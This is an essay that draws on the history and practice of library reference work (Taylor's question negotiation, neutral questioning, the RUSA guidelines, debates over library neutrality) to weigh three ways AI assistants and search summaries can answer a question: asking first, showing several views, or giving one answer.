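# Ask First, Show Several Views, or Give One Answer: What Library Reference Work Suggests for AI Assistants

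## Library reference desks and assistants that give one answer

Reference librarians help people find information, and have done so in an organised way since the late nineteenth century. They can respond to a question by asking what the person needs, setting out several sources and leaving the judgment to the reader, or supplying the answer. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, or put AI-written summaries above search results, have the same three options, and their products mostly supply the answer.

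Many people take the hormone melatonin to help them sleep. One way to reply to the question "Is melatonin safe?" is to ask who it is for and how long they would take it. A traveller with jet lag, the parent of a six-year-old who will not settle, and a man on blood thinners could all ask this question, but they need different information.

A librarian might also reply with several sources that differ, such as a review of clinical trials, a sleep clinic's guidance and a warning from pediatricians about months of nightly use. The reader would learn that few specialists worry about short-term use in adults but more worry about long-term use in children, and would have to decide how much weight to give each source.

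The assistant can also give one answer, such as "Yes, for most adults, at a low dose, for a few weeks." Someone standing in a pharmacy can act on that at once. But someone taking blood thinners, who should talk to a doctor first, might act on it too.

### What happens at a reference desk

Reference work begins with a particular person's question. At a lending desk the borrower has usually chosen the book already, and a cataloguer describes a book for whoever may look for it later. The encyclopedia article *Reference Services and Information Access* says that a US government report of 1893 listed "personal assistance" as one of five primary library practices, separately from book selection, classification, cataloguing and planning the building.

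Some questions need almost no discussion. The textbook chapter *Reference Librarianship* separates directional questions, about where something is, from "ready reference" questions, which ask for a single fact, and notes that directional questions usually need no interview. The interview in that phrase is the reference interview, the conversation in which a librarian finds out what a person needs, which may differ from what they first asked. (The library scholar Robert Taylor later named one reason for the gap, the "compromised need": a question the asker has already reshaped to fit what the library seems able to supply.)

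Reference service grew out of free public libraries. The textbook chapter *History and Functions of Reference Service* reports that Boston's opened in March 1854 and lent more than 35,000 volumes in under six months, and that by 1876 there were 188 such libraries in 11 American states. The new readers had learned to read at school but had never been taught to use a library, so they asked the librarians.

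In 1876 Samuel Green, who ran the public library in Worcester, Massachusetts, spoke about helping readers in person at the first conference of the American Library Association. *Library Journal* printed his paper as "Personal Relations Between Librarians and Readers", and librarians generally treat it as the founding text of reference service. The practice was older, as the librarian of Columbia College had described helping students with their research in 1857, but Green argued publicly that it was part of the job.

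Green's paper already contains all three ways of responding to a question, though they conflict somewhat. Genz (1998), in *Working the Reference Desk*, quotes the main passages. Green thought a librarian should be as unwilling to let an inquirer leave without an answer as a shopkeeper is to lose a sale, which favors supplying the answer. He also wanted an assistant who would consult with everyone who asked for help choosing books, and who would make people comfortable enough to say what they wanted. He warned against dependence too, and thought that however much help a reader needed, the librarian should also teach that reader to manage alone.

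Green also had a practical motive. He argued that the more help librarians gave, the more convinced citizens would become that the library was useful, and the more money they would vote for books and staff.

Some librarians disagreed, according to the article *Reference service* in *College & Research Libraries News*. They did not want to answer frivolous questions, or thought readers should rely on catalogues and book lists, which librarians should spend their time improving. Libraries that did offer personal help mostly avoided giving answers at first. Genz describes a model in which the assistant welcomed readers and directed them to suitable works but did none of the work for them. Ainsworth Spofford, the long-serving Librarian of Congress, wrote in 1900 that the librarian should point the way and that "to travel the road is the business of the reader himself". Genz reports two justifications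 for this approach: a long session with one reader took time from the others, and too much help would do nothing for the reader's self-development.

The first of those is a fact about staffing, since a library with two people at the desk cannot research everyone's question, whatever its principles. This matters when someone cites the librarians' tradition as evidence that it is better for people to find things out for themselves. The tradition was partly a way of rationing labour, and an AI assistant can answer a million people at once.

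In 1915 William Warner Bishop, who supervised the reading room at the Library of Congress, told the American Library Association's conference that a reference librarian needed tact, a good memory and the ability to pick out "the actual thing wanted in the haze of the first questions". The profession had therefore recognised quite early that the first question is often a poor guide to the need. Reference work was also becoming a separate job. Kaplan (1947), in *The Early History of Reference Service in the United States*, listed the marks of the modern service as including a staff devoted wholly or largely to reference work, open reference shelves, good catalogues and a general willingness to help.

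INFLIBNET's *Reference Service*, a teaching text from India's university library network, lists Green's four functions of a reference librarian: teaching people to use the library, answering their questions, helping them choose what to read and promoting the library in its community. Tyckoson (2003), in *On the desirableness of personal relations between librarians and readers*, wrote that these four were still the core of reference service. The list includes both teaching and answering, but it has no rule for choosing between them when a librarian has time for only one.

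### From a list of links to one answer

For most of its history, a web search engine worked more like a catalogue than a reference desk. It returned a ranked list of pages for the words a user typed. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) says that Google chose what to surface, while users chose what to read and whom to trust. Users couldn't see how the pages were ranked, and few looked far down the list, but they could at least see that there were several sources and who had published them.

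Google then began placing answers above the list in featured snippets, boxes that each quote a passage from one web page. Google shows a snippet, and usually only one, when its systems determine that a short excerpt from a website is enough. The snippet keeps the publisher's words and links to the page. But readers lose the rest of that page, and they lose the comparison with competing pages, which now sit below something that already looks like the answer.

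Google recommends snippets for people who talk to their device. A voice assistant that reads a snippet aloud goes further, since the listener gets no list of results and learns only the name of the source, if the device says it. Voice and image searches together make up more than one in six US searches, according to Digital Watch's *Google says AI Mode surpasses one billion monthly users*.

AI summaries remove the publisher's wording as well. Google's AI Overviews uses a language model to write a short answer from several pages, with links to them. If two of the pages disagree, the reader finds out only if the model includes the disagreement in the summary. The links only partly reconstruct the old list of results. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the websites cited in the summaries did not appear in the first page of results for the same search.

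People also follow links less often. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased the number of searches without a click by 33%. Participants reported no greater satisfaction.

Chat assistants replace the results page with one reply, which includes links if the assistant has searched the web and the designers chose to show them. But chat also restores the back-and-forth of the reference desk, which the ranked list never had. A chat assistant can ask who the melatonin is for, so for the first time since people moved from the desk to the search box, a reference interview is technically possible at the scale of a search engine.

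Search and chat are becoming less distinct. In July, Google's chief executive told investors that the company had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search, into one experience (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

Google's *Q2 earnings call* put AI Overviews at over 2 billion monthly users in mid-2025, and PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reported more than 2.5 billion in 2026. Pichai's July figures were over 1 billion monthly users for AI Mode and 950 million for the Gemini app, Google's chat assistant. The Gemini app had reached 1 billion by the end of October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Many people use more than one of these products, so the figures can't be added together. They measure use, which was also Green's measure of a library's success, but use is weak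 evidence that people got what they needed.

Google shows a written summary for only some searches. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending US queries through Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got an AI Overview on 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Trending queries lean heavily towards that week's news, so 13.7% is probably a poor estimate for searches in general. That bias is less likely to account for the gap between questions and other queries. The searches most like something a person would say to a librarian are therefore the ones most likely to get a single written answer. Politically sensitive topics got summaries much less often, so Google already withholds them for some questions, though it does not publish the criteria.

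### Settled, disputed and underspecified questions

Whether one answer is a good response depends on whether the question is settled or disputed. A question is settled if the evidence supports one answer, even if many people argue about it. For example, the evidence shows that vaccines do not cause autism. A question is disputed if informed people disagree about it, either because the evidence is inconclusive, as it is on the effects of giving a child melatonin for years, or because their values differ, as they do on assisted dying. Two doctors can accept all the same studies on assisted dying and still vote opposite ways.

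Google makes a similar distinction. Its policy is that featured snippets on civic, historical, medical and scientific topics of public interest should not contradict well-established or expert consensus. The rule covers only the snippet, so a page that contradicts the consensus can still appear in the list below. This is presumably because an answer box looks more like an endorsement than a link far down the list does. The policy gives no test for the hard part, which is deciding when a consensus exists.

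An underspecified question leaves out something the answer depends on, such as the time, place or purpose. "What is the minimum wage?" has no answer until someone names a country and a year, and then it is settled. A question is underspecified because of how someone worded it, but whether it is settled or disputed depends on the evidence and on people's values, so a question can be both underspecified and disputed. "Is melatonin safe?" is an example, because it doesn't say who would take it or for how long. The answer is close to settled for a healthy adult taking it for a week of jet lag, but disputed for a six-year-old taking it with no end date.

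People seem to be putting more into their questions. Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, reports Pichai's figure that AI Mode queries run about three times longer than traditional searches. The extra detail should help, but a long question can still leave out the one fact that matters, particularly when the person does not know it matters. For example, someone on blood thinners who asks about melatonin has no reason to mention them if they do not know the two can interact.

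An answer can affect both the accuracy of a reader's beliefs and the reader's attitudes. Accuracy is whether a belief matches the evidence, and researchers test it by scoring people's replies against a known answer. Attitude is what someone favours or opposes, and researchers usually measure it on a scale from strong opposition to strong support. Two people can know the same facts about the minimum wage and disagree about raising it. An AI summary could therefore push millions of readers towards one side without containing a false sentence. Checking its claims against the cited pages, as Xu and colleagues did when they found 11% of claims unsupported, would not detect this influence.

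### Three problems, three responses

Asking first helps when the person's intent is unclear. Showing several views helps when there is real disagreement, because a single verdict would mean that someone else had chosen among the experts or values for them. Giving one answer helps when the person lacks time or expertise. Most people cannot weigh four clinical trials against each other, and many others have better uses for their time.

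The same responses do harm when used on the wrong problem. A person who wants the boiling point of water does not want to be asked about their goals. Presenting a discredited claim about vaccines and the evidence against it as equally supported is false balance, and it leaves the reader less well informed than a plain "no" would. A confident answer to a disputed question may keep the reader from learning that it is disputed.

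A clarifying question, which the librarian or assistant asks before answering, only postpones the choice between giving several views and giving one answer. The alternative to asking is guessing what the person meant. Asking takes some of the person's time and effort, and it helps only if their reply would change what comes next, as it often would with melatonin. The parent of the six-year-old has left out the child's age, is asking about something on which specialists disagree, and would like to know before bedtime.

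## The case for asking what the person needs before answering

The parent knows the child's age but asks only "Is melatonin safe?" Librarians usually explain this kind of gap with an idea from Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968). Taylor, who ran a college library, had taped long interviews with librarians about how they find out what people want. They worked in special libraries, the kind that a company or laboratory keeps for its own staff. He thought finding out what people want was hard because the person asking has to describe "not something he knows, but rather something he does not know".

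### Four levels of need

Taylor described four levels of information need. The visceral need is the actual need before the person has expressed it, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction. The conscious need is the person's mental description of it, which is probably ambiguous and rambling. The formalized need is a clear, concrete statement of the question, whether or not any library could answer it. The compromised need is the question as the person puts it to the library, trimmed to fit what they expect the library to have. Taylor said the four levels were convenient points along a continuum.

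The parent's question might begin as some weeks of unease at bedtime, when the boy chews his melatonin gummy and falls asleep (visceral). The unease turns into a muddle of thoughts: he does sleep now, but he has been taking these since September, the label doesn't mention months of use, and maybe the trouble is really the new school (conscious). With a few minutes and a patient friend, the parent could ask whether a healthy six-year-old can safely take a low dose every night for half a year, and how to stop (formalized). At the desk, the parent guesses that a library has books about medicines but nothing about this particular boy, and asks "Is melatonin safe?" (compromised).

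The compromised question is shorter and simpler than the need behind it, so it is easy to answer, but the answer can easily miss that need. Taylor noticed that people tend to put their first question in definite terms, even naming a particular book or magazine, so confident wording doesn't reliably show that they have asked for what they need.

Long (1989), in *Question Negotiation in the Archival Setting*, gives an invented example of a failure that nobody would notice. A researcher asks a university archive about Professor Smith, a sociologist there around 1900. The archivist finds plenty of biographical material and considers the request met. But the researcher is studying relief work after the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, and asked about Smith, who took part in it, because archives seemed likely to keep professors' papers. The archive also has extensive records of the relief work, which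 the researcher may never hear about. Long adds that people also ask too broadly, believing that a large request will bring large results.

Taylor says the librarian should work backwards from the compromised question to the formalized need, and sometimes to the conscious one, before planning a search. This is easier when people treat the librarian as a colleague, because they bring a rougher question earlier. Many people don't, and one librarian told Taylor, "For most people, I am the information system."

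The four levels have less evidence behind them than their fame suggests. Pikas (2007), in *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians*, points out that they did not come from Taylor's interviews. He had presented them in an earlier paper, where he credited them partly to another author. Pikas also notes that Taylor reported almost nothing about how he chose his interviewees or analysed the tapes. Many librarians and designers of search systems have found the levels a useful description, but Taylor did not test them.

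### Five things to find out

From the interviews, Taylor identified five things that librarians try to learn, which he called filters: the subject, the person's motivation, their personal characteristics, how the question relates to the way the files are organised, and what sort of answer they would accept. He listed them roughly in the order they come up, though a single remark can cover several.

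To identify the subject, the librarian has to find out what it includes and excludes. The parent means a child taking the supplement every night, not the hormone the body makes or a week of use for jet lag. One of Taylor's librarians described a man who asked for "contact terminals". The librarian suggested spring terminals and then soldered ones before the man explained that he meant the wrapped type. Sometimes the librarian pauses to do a quick search, then asks whether this is the right area.

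Taylor thought motivation was probably the most important of the five, because people who can't define what they want can often say why they need it. A parent deciding about tonight's dose needs something different from a parent preparing for an appointment with a pediatrician next week. Learning the reason can also change the subject of the search. If the underlying problem is that the boy won't settle, a guide to bedtime routines might help more than anything about melatonin. Taylor's interviewees had seen even bigger changes. A request for an address in a directory became a search on molds, and someone who wanted to check whether a certain place existed turned out to need information on rat repellents.

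Personal characteristics include what the person already knows, whether they have used the library before and, in a company, their status in the organisation. A nurse could use a clinical review that most parents would find hard to follow. The librarian also needs to know whether the person at the desk is asking for someone else. In Taylor's example, a vice president has sent a researcher to the library as a "messenger", and the researcher may not know what the information is for. The librarian then has to bring the vice president into the conversation without embarrassing the researcher. A parent who is asking because their spouse is worried is in much the same position as the researcher.

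The librarian also has to translate the question into catalogue or database terms. The parent says "sleep gummies", while an index might use "dietary supplements" or "sleep disorders in children". Taylor's interviewees also asked people for clues, such as a half-remembered issue of an engineering journal. One compared the interview to a game of chess in which only the librarian knows the rules. Another said, "We redefine the problem to match the search strategy." Taylor remarked that this, taken literally, could redefine librarianship. It could also compromise the question a second time, since the librarian would be changing it to fit the files.

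Finally, the librarian tries to learn what the person would accept as an answer. The parent probably wants one readable page before bedtime. Someone who says "I need this in 30 minutes" has largely decided the form of the answer and how many questions the librarian can ask. But people can't always use what they will accept. One librarian told Taylor that engineers who received conflicting measurements were supposed to weigh them, but guessed that only 1% did. Some of the rest took the number on top of the pile.

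A person's question can change even after a thorough interview at the start. Taylor had about twenty students at Lehigh University each record a search of their own. One wanted to know how the amplifier in a particular Philco memory unit worked, ran out of sources, and changed the question to how engineers analyse amplifiers of that general type. Taylor therefore treated a question as something that changes while the person looks for an answer.

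Taylor also wondered whether a machine could do some of the asking. ELIZA, an early conversation program, could pose the question "What do you intend to do with this information?" He expected the system to be able to do little with the reply, but thought that having to give one might still make people define and limit what they were looking for. If so, a clarifying question could help people even when the system makes poor use of their replies, and experiments with AI assistants can test this.

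### Describing what one does not know

Taylor's compromised need depends partly on what people expect of the library. In *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) attributed the difficulty to the asker's own knowledge, so even someone who knew the library's holdings by heart would have it. A person in an "anomalous state of knowledge", as they called it, recognises that what they know about a topic is inadequate for a problem they face, but generally can't specify what would fix it. Belkin and his colleagues presented this as a restatement, and perhaps an extension, of Taylor's ideas.

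Belkin and colleagues were criticising search systems that return whichever document best matches the request. Such a system works well only if people can specify what they need and their requests resemble the documents that would meet that need. They thought both assumptions were usually false, because a document sets out what its author knows, while a request comes from someone who lacks that knowledge. For example, when the man doesn't think to mention his blood thinners, nothing in his words would lead a search to put the page with the warning first.

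They proposed asking the user to describe the problem in two or three paragraphs instead of entering a query. A program would turn the description into a network of associated words, and the system would choose a search method to suit that network. It would then show the user a document, explain why it chose that document, and use the user's reaction to judge whether the document suited the problem and whether the need had changed. They admitted that getting people to state the problem was "old hat to reference librarians".

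In a design study with 35 people, the researchers judged that only two had needs that plain matching would suit. This is limited evidence against the search box because it rests on the researchers' intuitions about the word networks. They had not yet built the whole system or compared its results with those of an ordinary search.

One objection is that many people mean exactly what they ask. Belkin and colleagues concede that people can sometimes specify precisely what they need, but think this is less usual. Taylor similarly distinguished a "command", a request for a specific item, from a "question", which is open to negotiation. He accepted that someone might know exactly which book they want, but doubted that most people know how the library organises its files. Librarians have disagreed about which questions need clarifying. In 1986 Patrick Wilson challenged the assumption that they all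 do, in *The Face Value Rule in Reference Work*. Catherine Ross defended the reference interview in a 2003 article, writing in the title that it belongs in "Every (Well, Almost Every)" reference transaction.

Librarians mainly reply that they can't tell from the wording who wants exactly what they asked for. A request for a copy of *Aviation Week* sounds complete, but one of Taylor's interviewees had seen such a request grow into a company proposal on commercial aviation. Another recommended being "eternally suspicious". This reply is only half convincing, because the evidence is mostly stories that librarians found worth telling. Long says that most archivists have a funny story about what a person really wanted. Librarians have little reason to tell one about an engineer who asked for *Aviation Week* and needed nothing else. Taylor also chose special librarians partly because they handle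 substantive questions, which probably need more discussion than the average question at a public library. So the stories show that the gap between what people ask for and what they need exists and can be very large, but not how common it is.

They do justify a quick precaution. A librarian can rephrase the question and ask whether that is right, which takes only a few seconds if the person meant what they said.

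### Neutral questioning

When the librarian does need to know more, the wording of the questions matters. In *Neutral questioning* (1986), Brenda Dervin, a communication scholar, and Patricia Dewdney, a library researcher, proposed a method for choosing questions. They drew on 13 years of research that treated looking for information as "sense making", in which a person in some situation runs into a gap in their understanding and hopes to put the missing information to some use. The librarian asks about the situation, the gap and the use.

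A closed question offers a narrow set of replies, often just yes or no. An open question lets people reply in their own words, and Radford and Connaway (2007), in *Are We Getting Warmer?*, quote Dervin and Dewdney's description of open questions as "invitations to talk". Neutral questions are open, but they are more directed than "Tell me more". Lin (2010), in *Neutral Questioning*, explains that the librarian stays in control of the conversation by keeping it on those three elements. ("Neutral" means here that the wording does not presume a reply. Whether a library should be neutral between opposing views is a separate dispute.)

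For the melatonin question, a librarian might choose between wordings like these:

| What the librarian asks about | Neutral question | Closed question |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | "What happened that made you want to look into this?" | "Is it for you?" |
| Gap | "What are you unsure about?" | "Do you want a list of side effects?" |
| Use | "How are you hoping to use this information?" | "Is this for a school assignment?" |

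Each closed question contains a guess by the librarian. If the parent answers "no" to "Is it for you?", the librarian has ruled out one person and must guess again. If the librarian asks the neutral question about the situation, the parent might reply that their son is six and has taken melatonin every night since September, which tells the librarian most of the subject and much of the motivation. Closed questions are more useful later, when the librarian has a fair idea of the need and wants to confirm it or choose between two kinds of source.

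Trainers often tell librarians not to ask "Why do you want to know?", even though it seems to be the quickest way to learn the intended use. *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview* uses linguistics and philosophy to explain the advice. "Why" questions are ambiguous, which can lead to unproductive or even hostile replies. The parent might hear a practical question, or a hint that good parents don't give their children sleeping aids. The article recommends either neutral questioning or putting the "why" in context. For example, the librarian could explain that the advice for children differs from the advice for adults, and then ask who would be taking the sleeping aid.

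### The professional guidelines and the closing check

The American Library Association's reference division, now the Reference and User Services Association (RUSA), adopted written guidelines for the interview in 1996 and has revised them three times. According to the history appended to a draft of the latest revision, RUSA's *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers 2022* (2022), the first committee wanted to identify observable behaviour associated with users' good opinion of the service. That is a reasonable aim, but users can think well of a librarian who gave them a wrong answer.

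RUSA adopted the current edition of its guidelines in 2023, and *RUSA 參考與資訊服務提供者行為指南 2023年更新版* (2024) reprints it with a Chinese translation. The guidelines have six parts: inclusion, approachability, engagement, searching, evaluation and closure. Engagement covers most of the interview. The librarian listens until the person has stated the full need, asks open and closed questions, then restates the question and asks the person to confirm it. While searching, the librarian asks what the person has already tried, explains the choice of sources and checks the results against the need. RUSA's 2022 draft includes sample questions, such as "How much information do you need?" and "Do you need current or historical information?"

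Before the conversation ends, the librarian should confirm that the person has what they needed and invite them to come back with more questions. This check can catch a mistake from any earlier stage, including skipping the interview. Long's researcher, holding a folder about Professor Smith, could then mention the earthquake. But people can report only the gaps they know about, so the man on blood thinners, having read that melatonin is safe for most adults, would say that his question had been answered.

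Asking questions takes time, and some people would rather have a rough answer now than a better one after four questions. The guidelines address this partly by having librarians ask about the person's priorities and try to finish within the time available. Taylor argued that an interview is quicker than ordinary conversation because the librarian directs it. Librarians can also answer and ask in the same message. Ask a Librarian, a statewide chat and text reference service, advises staff who need clarification by text message to try including some general information with their question. A reply to the parent could say in a sentence how the advice differs for adults and children, then ask who the melatonin is for, so that someone in a hurry would learn something even if they didn't reply.

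This seems the best of the replies because it makes the question optional, but it does less for people waiting in line at a busy desk. Taylor himself wrote that librarians could not physically handle existing demand, let alone what might come. Taking a few minutes for the librarian's questions is worthwhile only if it leads to better answers. Researchers have tested whether it does by posing as library users and asking questions with known answers.

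### Asking about purpose without prying

The 2023 guidelines give three reasons people may not ask for what they need. They may ask only for what they think a library worker can answer, what they can put into words at that moment, or what they are comfortable sharing with a stranger. Taylor and Belkin had covered the first two. In the third case, the person may know exactly what they need and have decided not to say it. A woman who asks for a general book on family law might be planning to leave her husband, and a librarian who presses her for the "real" question would be overriding her decision to keep that private.

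Taylor's interviewees had less reason to worry about this. One of them liked to ask strangers which group they worked with and who led it. That is normal when the librarian and the engineer work for the same employer, but it would be prying at a public library.

RUSA's *Health and Medical Reference Guidelines* (2015) cover health questions, where the problem is probably worst. Staff should still conduct a thorough interview, but with as little discomfort to the person as possible. They should not judge, or assume from the type of library how someone will use the information. They should keep every request confidential, whether it comes in person or online, and discuss it outside the library only to get help, with the person's knowledge and consent. The 2022 draft of the general guidelines adds that libraries should not share identifiable transcripts outside the organisation. A promise of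 confidentiality has to cover more in chat than at a desk, because chat leaves a transcript.

Defenders of neutral questioning can add that it lets people decide how much to reveal. If asked "How are you hoping to use this information?", the parent can say "I just want to read up on it", and a tactful librarian won't press further. But the choice is not entirely free. Long points out that the librarian or archivist has power over the person asking, who depends on them for the information, and some people will explain themselves because they think they have to.

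A closed question may be kinder when the subject is sensitive. To answer "Is it for an adult or a child?", the parent only has to give the one fact that the librarian's answer depends on, rather than the whole story that an open question invites. The librarian could also skip the question and give the guidance for both, though the parent would then have more to read.

Under the health guidelines, staff may help people find sources and check them for bias and reliability, but may not interpret or recommend treatments. A librarian who has learned that the boy is six and has taken melatonin since September can find the pediatricians' guidance and suggest calling his doctor, but should not tell the parent whether to give him another gummy tonight.

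## The case for showing several views and leaving the judgment to the reader

A librarian who cannot advise the parent on treatment can still offer several good sources that disagree about nightly melatonin and let the parent decide. Health librarians do this partly because they aren't doctors. But many librarians think they should also leave the judgment to the reader on politics, religion and history, where they may know more than the reader. They usually call this neutrality, the professional norm that a library serves all views and does not promote its own, though they disagree about what it requires.

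American librarians came to this position fairly late. *Reexamining the Origins of the Adoption of the ALA’s Library Bill* (Campbell, 2014) draws on Evelyn Geller's history of library censorship. According to Geller, the founders of the American Library Association mostly avoided controversial books and approved of the librarian as a moral censor, and librarians gave up their open commitment to censorship between 1923 and 1930. Over the next decade, they watched Nazi Germany ban and burn books.

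### The Library Bill of Rights and the code of ethics

In December 1938 the American Library Association adopted a national plan under which libraries had a duty to supply material on all sides of controversial subjects, and the librarian "must not become a propagandist". Six months later the association's council adopted the Library's Bill of Rights, copying most of it from a statement Forrest Spaulding had written for the public library in Des Moines, Iowa. The preamble, quoted in the association's *First Library Bill of Rights?*, warned of growing intolerance and censorship in many parts of the world. Under the Bill, libraries were to buy books representing all sides of disputed questions and open their meeting rooms to all groups on equal terms. The association's manual traces the Bill to the banning of *The Grapes of Wrath*, but Campbell found that most of the organised bans came after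 the Bill.

The current text is in the American Library Association's *B.2 Intellectual Freedom (Old Number 53)*. Under its second article, libraries should provide material "presenting all points of view on current and historical issues" and should not remove anything because of partisan or doctrinal disapproval. Under the fifth, nobody should lose the right to use a library because of their origin, age, background or views.

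An earlier version of the Bill protected only books "of sound factual authority" from removal. Pike County Library's *2.2 Library Bill of Rights* has kept that condition, but the association dropped it in 1967. The old phrase gave librarians grounds for removing a book that was false. Without it, the Bill does not distinguish between settled and disputed questions, at least in deciding which books stay on the shelves.

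The American Library Association's (ALA) Code of Ethics covers the librarian's own conduct. Its first principle promises "accurate, unbiased, and courteous responses to all requests" (ALA, *ALA Professional Ethics*). Its seventh commits librarians to keeping their personal beliefs from interfering with access to information (ALA, *B.1 Core Values, Ethics, and Core Competencies (Old Number 40)*). The code has no rule for a reader who thinks the accurate response is biased. The original 1939 code called for unbiased "recommendations", according to Cognotes' *Are Libraries Neutral?* (2018), so its drafters evidently expected librarians to recommend some things over others.

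The British librarian D. J. Foskett went further in *The Creed of a Librarian: No Politics, No Religion, No Morals* (1962). He thought a librarian helping a reader "ought virtually to vanish" as an individual and take up the reader's cause while the inquiry lasted. A librarian who helped a socialist at ten o'clock and a conservative at half past should be equally enthusiastic both times. He also thought people with strong beliefs of their own were better able to enter into someone else's.

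Foskett's creed, often cited as a defence of neutrality, doesn't quite imply that librarians should show several views. If a reader wants only the arguments against assisted dying, Foskett's librarian would willingly find them. A librarian following the Bill would want the library to hold the other side as well, but neither document settles whether the librarian should mention it to the reader.

American Libraries' *Are Libraries Neutral?* (2018) printed edited speeches from a debate the association held that year. James LaRue, who ran the association's Office for Intellectual Freedom, defined neutrality narrowly to mean that librarians do not deny anyone access to a shared resource because they dislike how that person thinks. He applied this to service, meeting rooms and collections. A librarian had asked him whether they had to give out a hate group's contact information on request, and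 LaRue's answer was yes.

### Why leave the judgment to the reader?

One argument for showing several views is that it respects readers' ability to reason. In 1930 the association's board opposed a clause in a tariff law that allowed officials to keep out foreign books. Campbell quotes the board's complaint that the clause treated Americans as "so stupid and untrustworthy" that reading about a revolution would make them revolutionaries. The association's policy on labels follows the same reasoning. It accepts labels that help people find a book but opposes "prejudicial" ones that warn them off it, because such labels presuppose that readers need direction in making up their minds.

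This argument combines the moral claim that adults are entitled to make up their own minds, even badly, with the empirical claim that they will usually do it well if they can see the competing views. Experiments on showing people both sides can test the empirical claim. Someone could accept the moral claim and still expect many readers to reach the wrong conclusion.

Another argument is that people of all views will trust a library only if it doesn't take sides. LaRue warned that once librarians, who are government officials, start deciding which groups are hate groups, people will stop trusting them and will be right to. Kathleen de la Peña McCook, a professor on the debate's panel, described a repairman who saw the Hillary Clinton signs in her house and called himself "a deplorable". He didn't think the public library was meant for families like his. She said, "We can't show them both sides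 if they don't come in."

The repairman's story doesn't show that neutrality produces trust. He stayed away from libraries even though their professional association had been officially committed to presenting all points of view for almost eighty years. McCook told the story partly as one about class, since her parents, who had not finished high school, had also been afraid to go in. None of the printed speeches included data on whether readers trust neutral libraries more.

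The remaining argument is that librarians make mistakes. The moral censors of the 1880s were sincere, and in the 1930s librarians were still arguing over whether public libraries should stock popular novels. A rule that lets librarians exclude what they are sure is harmful would have let earlier librarians exclude much that librarians now recommend. LaRue added that such a rule would eventually be used against the people who made it. *Neutrality in Library and Information Ethics*, by Oltmann, Knox and colleagues, summarises a related argument that no single view of the common good should prevail in a pluralistic society.

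The argument from fallibility is strongest on disputed questions. A librarian could easily be wrong about the long-term effects of melatonin on children, and questions about assisted dying may have no expert answer. The argument is much weaker for settled questions, such as the boiling point of water. Defenders can reply that whoever decides which questions are settled can also be wrong. That's true, but the risk of error is much greater for some questions than for others.

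### Four meanings of neutrality

In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Libraries and the Contested Terrain of “Neutrality”*, university librarian Rick Anderson pointed out that the speakers in 2018 had not really been debating each other. Nobody had first asked "neutral about what?", so each speaker had answered a different question. For *The concept of neutrality*, Macdonald and Birdi (2019) reviewed the literature and interviewed seven professionals to bring the competing conceptions together. The official documents are little help. As Dudley and Wright (2022) observe in *The Role of Multidimensional Library Neutrality in Advancing Social Justice*, the word "neutrality" appears in neither the Bill nor the code.

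At least four meanings are in use. Here is what each would involve for assisted dying:

| Meaning of neutrality | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Holding all views in the collection | The library has books by supporters and by opponents |
| Serving all users alike | Campaigners on either side get the same help and can book the same room |
| Withholding one's own opinion | The librarian doesn't tell readers which side is right |
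| Giving views equal weight | The library presents the two sides as equally strong |

Librarians can accept some of these and reject others. LaRue defended the first two. He did not ask for equal weight, since he expected even a perfectly balanced collection to shift with what the community wanted, what publishers produced and "the ongoing consensus of the field". Em Claire Knowles, who argued on the same side, came closer to asking for equal weight by calling for "balanced and unbiased choices". Knowles also said that librarians cannot set their opinions aside, and treated neutrality as something they must keep working at.

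Giving views equal weight has the least support in the association's documents, and on a settled question it is false balance. Many critics also seem to mean this when they accuse librarians of "both-sidesism". A library can hold a book that is wrong, and lend it to anyone, without its staff suggesting that the book might be right.

### Selection, classification and silence

Chris Bourg, who directed the libraries at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued against neutrality in 2018. She started from the dictionary definition of being neutral, which is taking no side. She argued that a town takes a side when it decides to have a public library, and when it decides how much to spend on it and where to put it.

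Bourg then turned to whether a library's collection can be neutral. In a 2016 survey, 51% of Americans favoured removing from their public library a book by a Muslim clergyman who preached hatred of the United States, and 35% favoured removing a book arguing that Black people are inferior. The library must either keep or remove each book, so keeping them all means siding with the people who want them kept.

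Libraries also have to make choices because their money and space are limited, and a principle of neutrality can't determine how many copies of a book to buy. Emily Drabinski, another panelist, said that a library that buys 45 copies of *Fire and Fury*, a bestseller about the Trump White House, can't also buy the run of books from Cave Canem, an organisation for Black poets.

Librarians also have to classify books, and the Dewey Decimal system, which many public libraries use, gives most of its religion class to the Bible and Christianity. Databases have gaps too. Online Searcher's *Neutral or Not* (2018) gives the example of a company directory that lists no Chinese companies. A librarian who searches it impartially will still give the client a skewed answer.

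R. David Lankes, who ran a library school, attacked the idea of serving everyone alike. A poor child who is learning to read needs more help from a library than a college graduate does, and librarians rightly give it. Lankes thought that librarians who ignored inequities in their communities became "instruments of oppression". But he approved of libraries that had organised harsh public conversations about racism and included the views of white supremacists to counter them. So he wanted librarians to have a purpose of their own, but was content for them to show people several views.

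The most serious objection is that staying silent helps those who already hold power. Emily Knox, a library scholar, said that a library that declines to support Black Lives Matter has made a decision, and that supposedly neutral decisions nearly always favour the status quo. Drabinski added that some people bear more of the harm than others. When a white supremacist group uses the meeting room, some people see it as an ordinary booking, but others are threatened by it.

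This charge has some support in history. In 1933 someone wrote to the association's board asking it to respond to the Nazi book burnings, and the board decided to do nothing, though few issues are closer to a librarian's work. Three years later the association held its conference in Richmond, Virginia, under the city's segregation laws, but it did set up a committee on racial discrimination as a result.

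The American Library Association's council accepted much of the critics' case on 25 January 2021. Its *Resolution to Condemn White Supremacy and Fascism as Antithetical to Library Work* stated that libraries had encouraged white supremacy, partly through "a misplaced emphasis on neutrality". The council apologised and asked a working group to review "neutrality rhetoric" and find alternatives.

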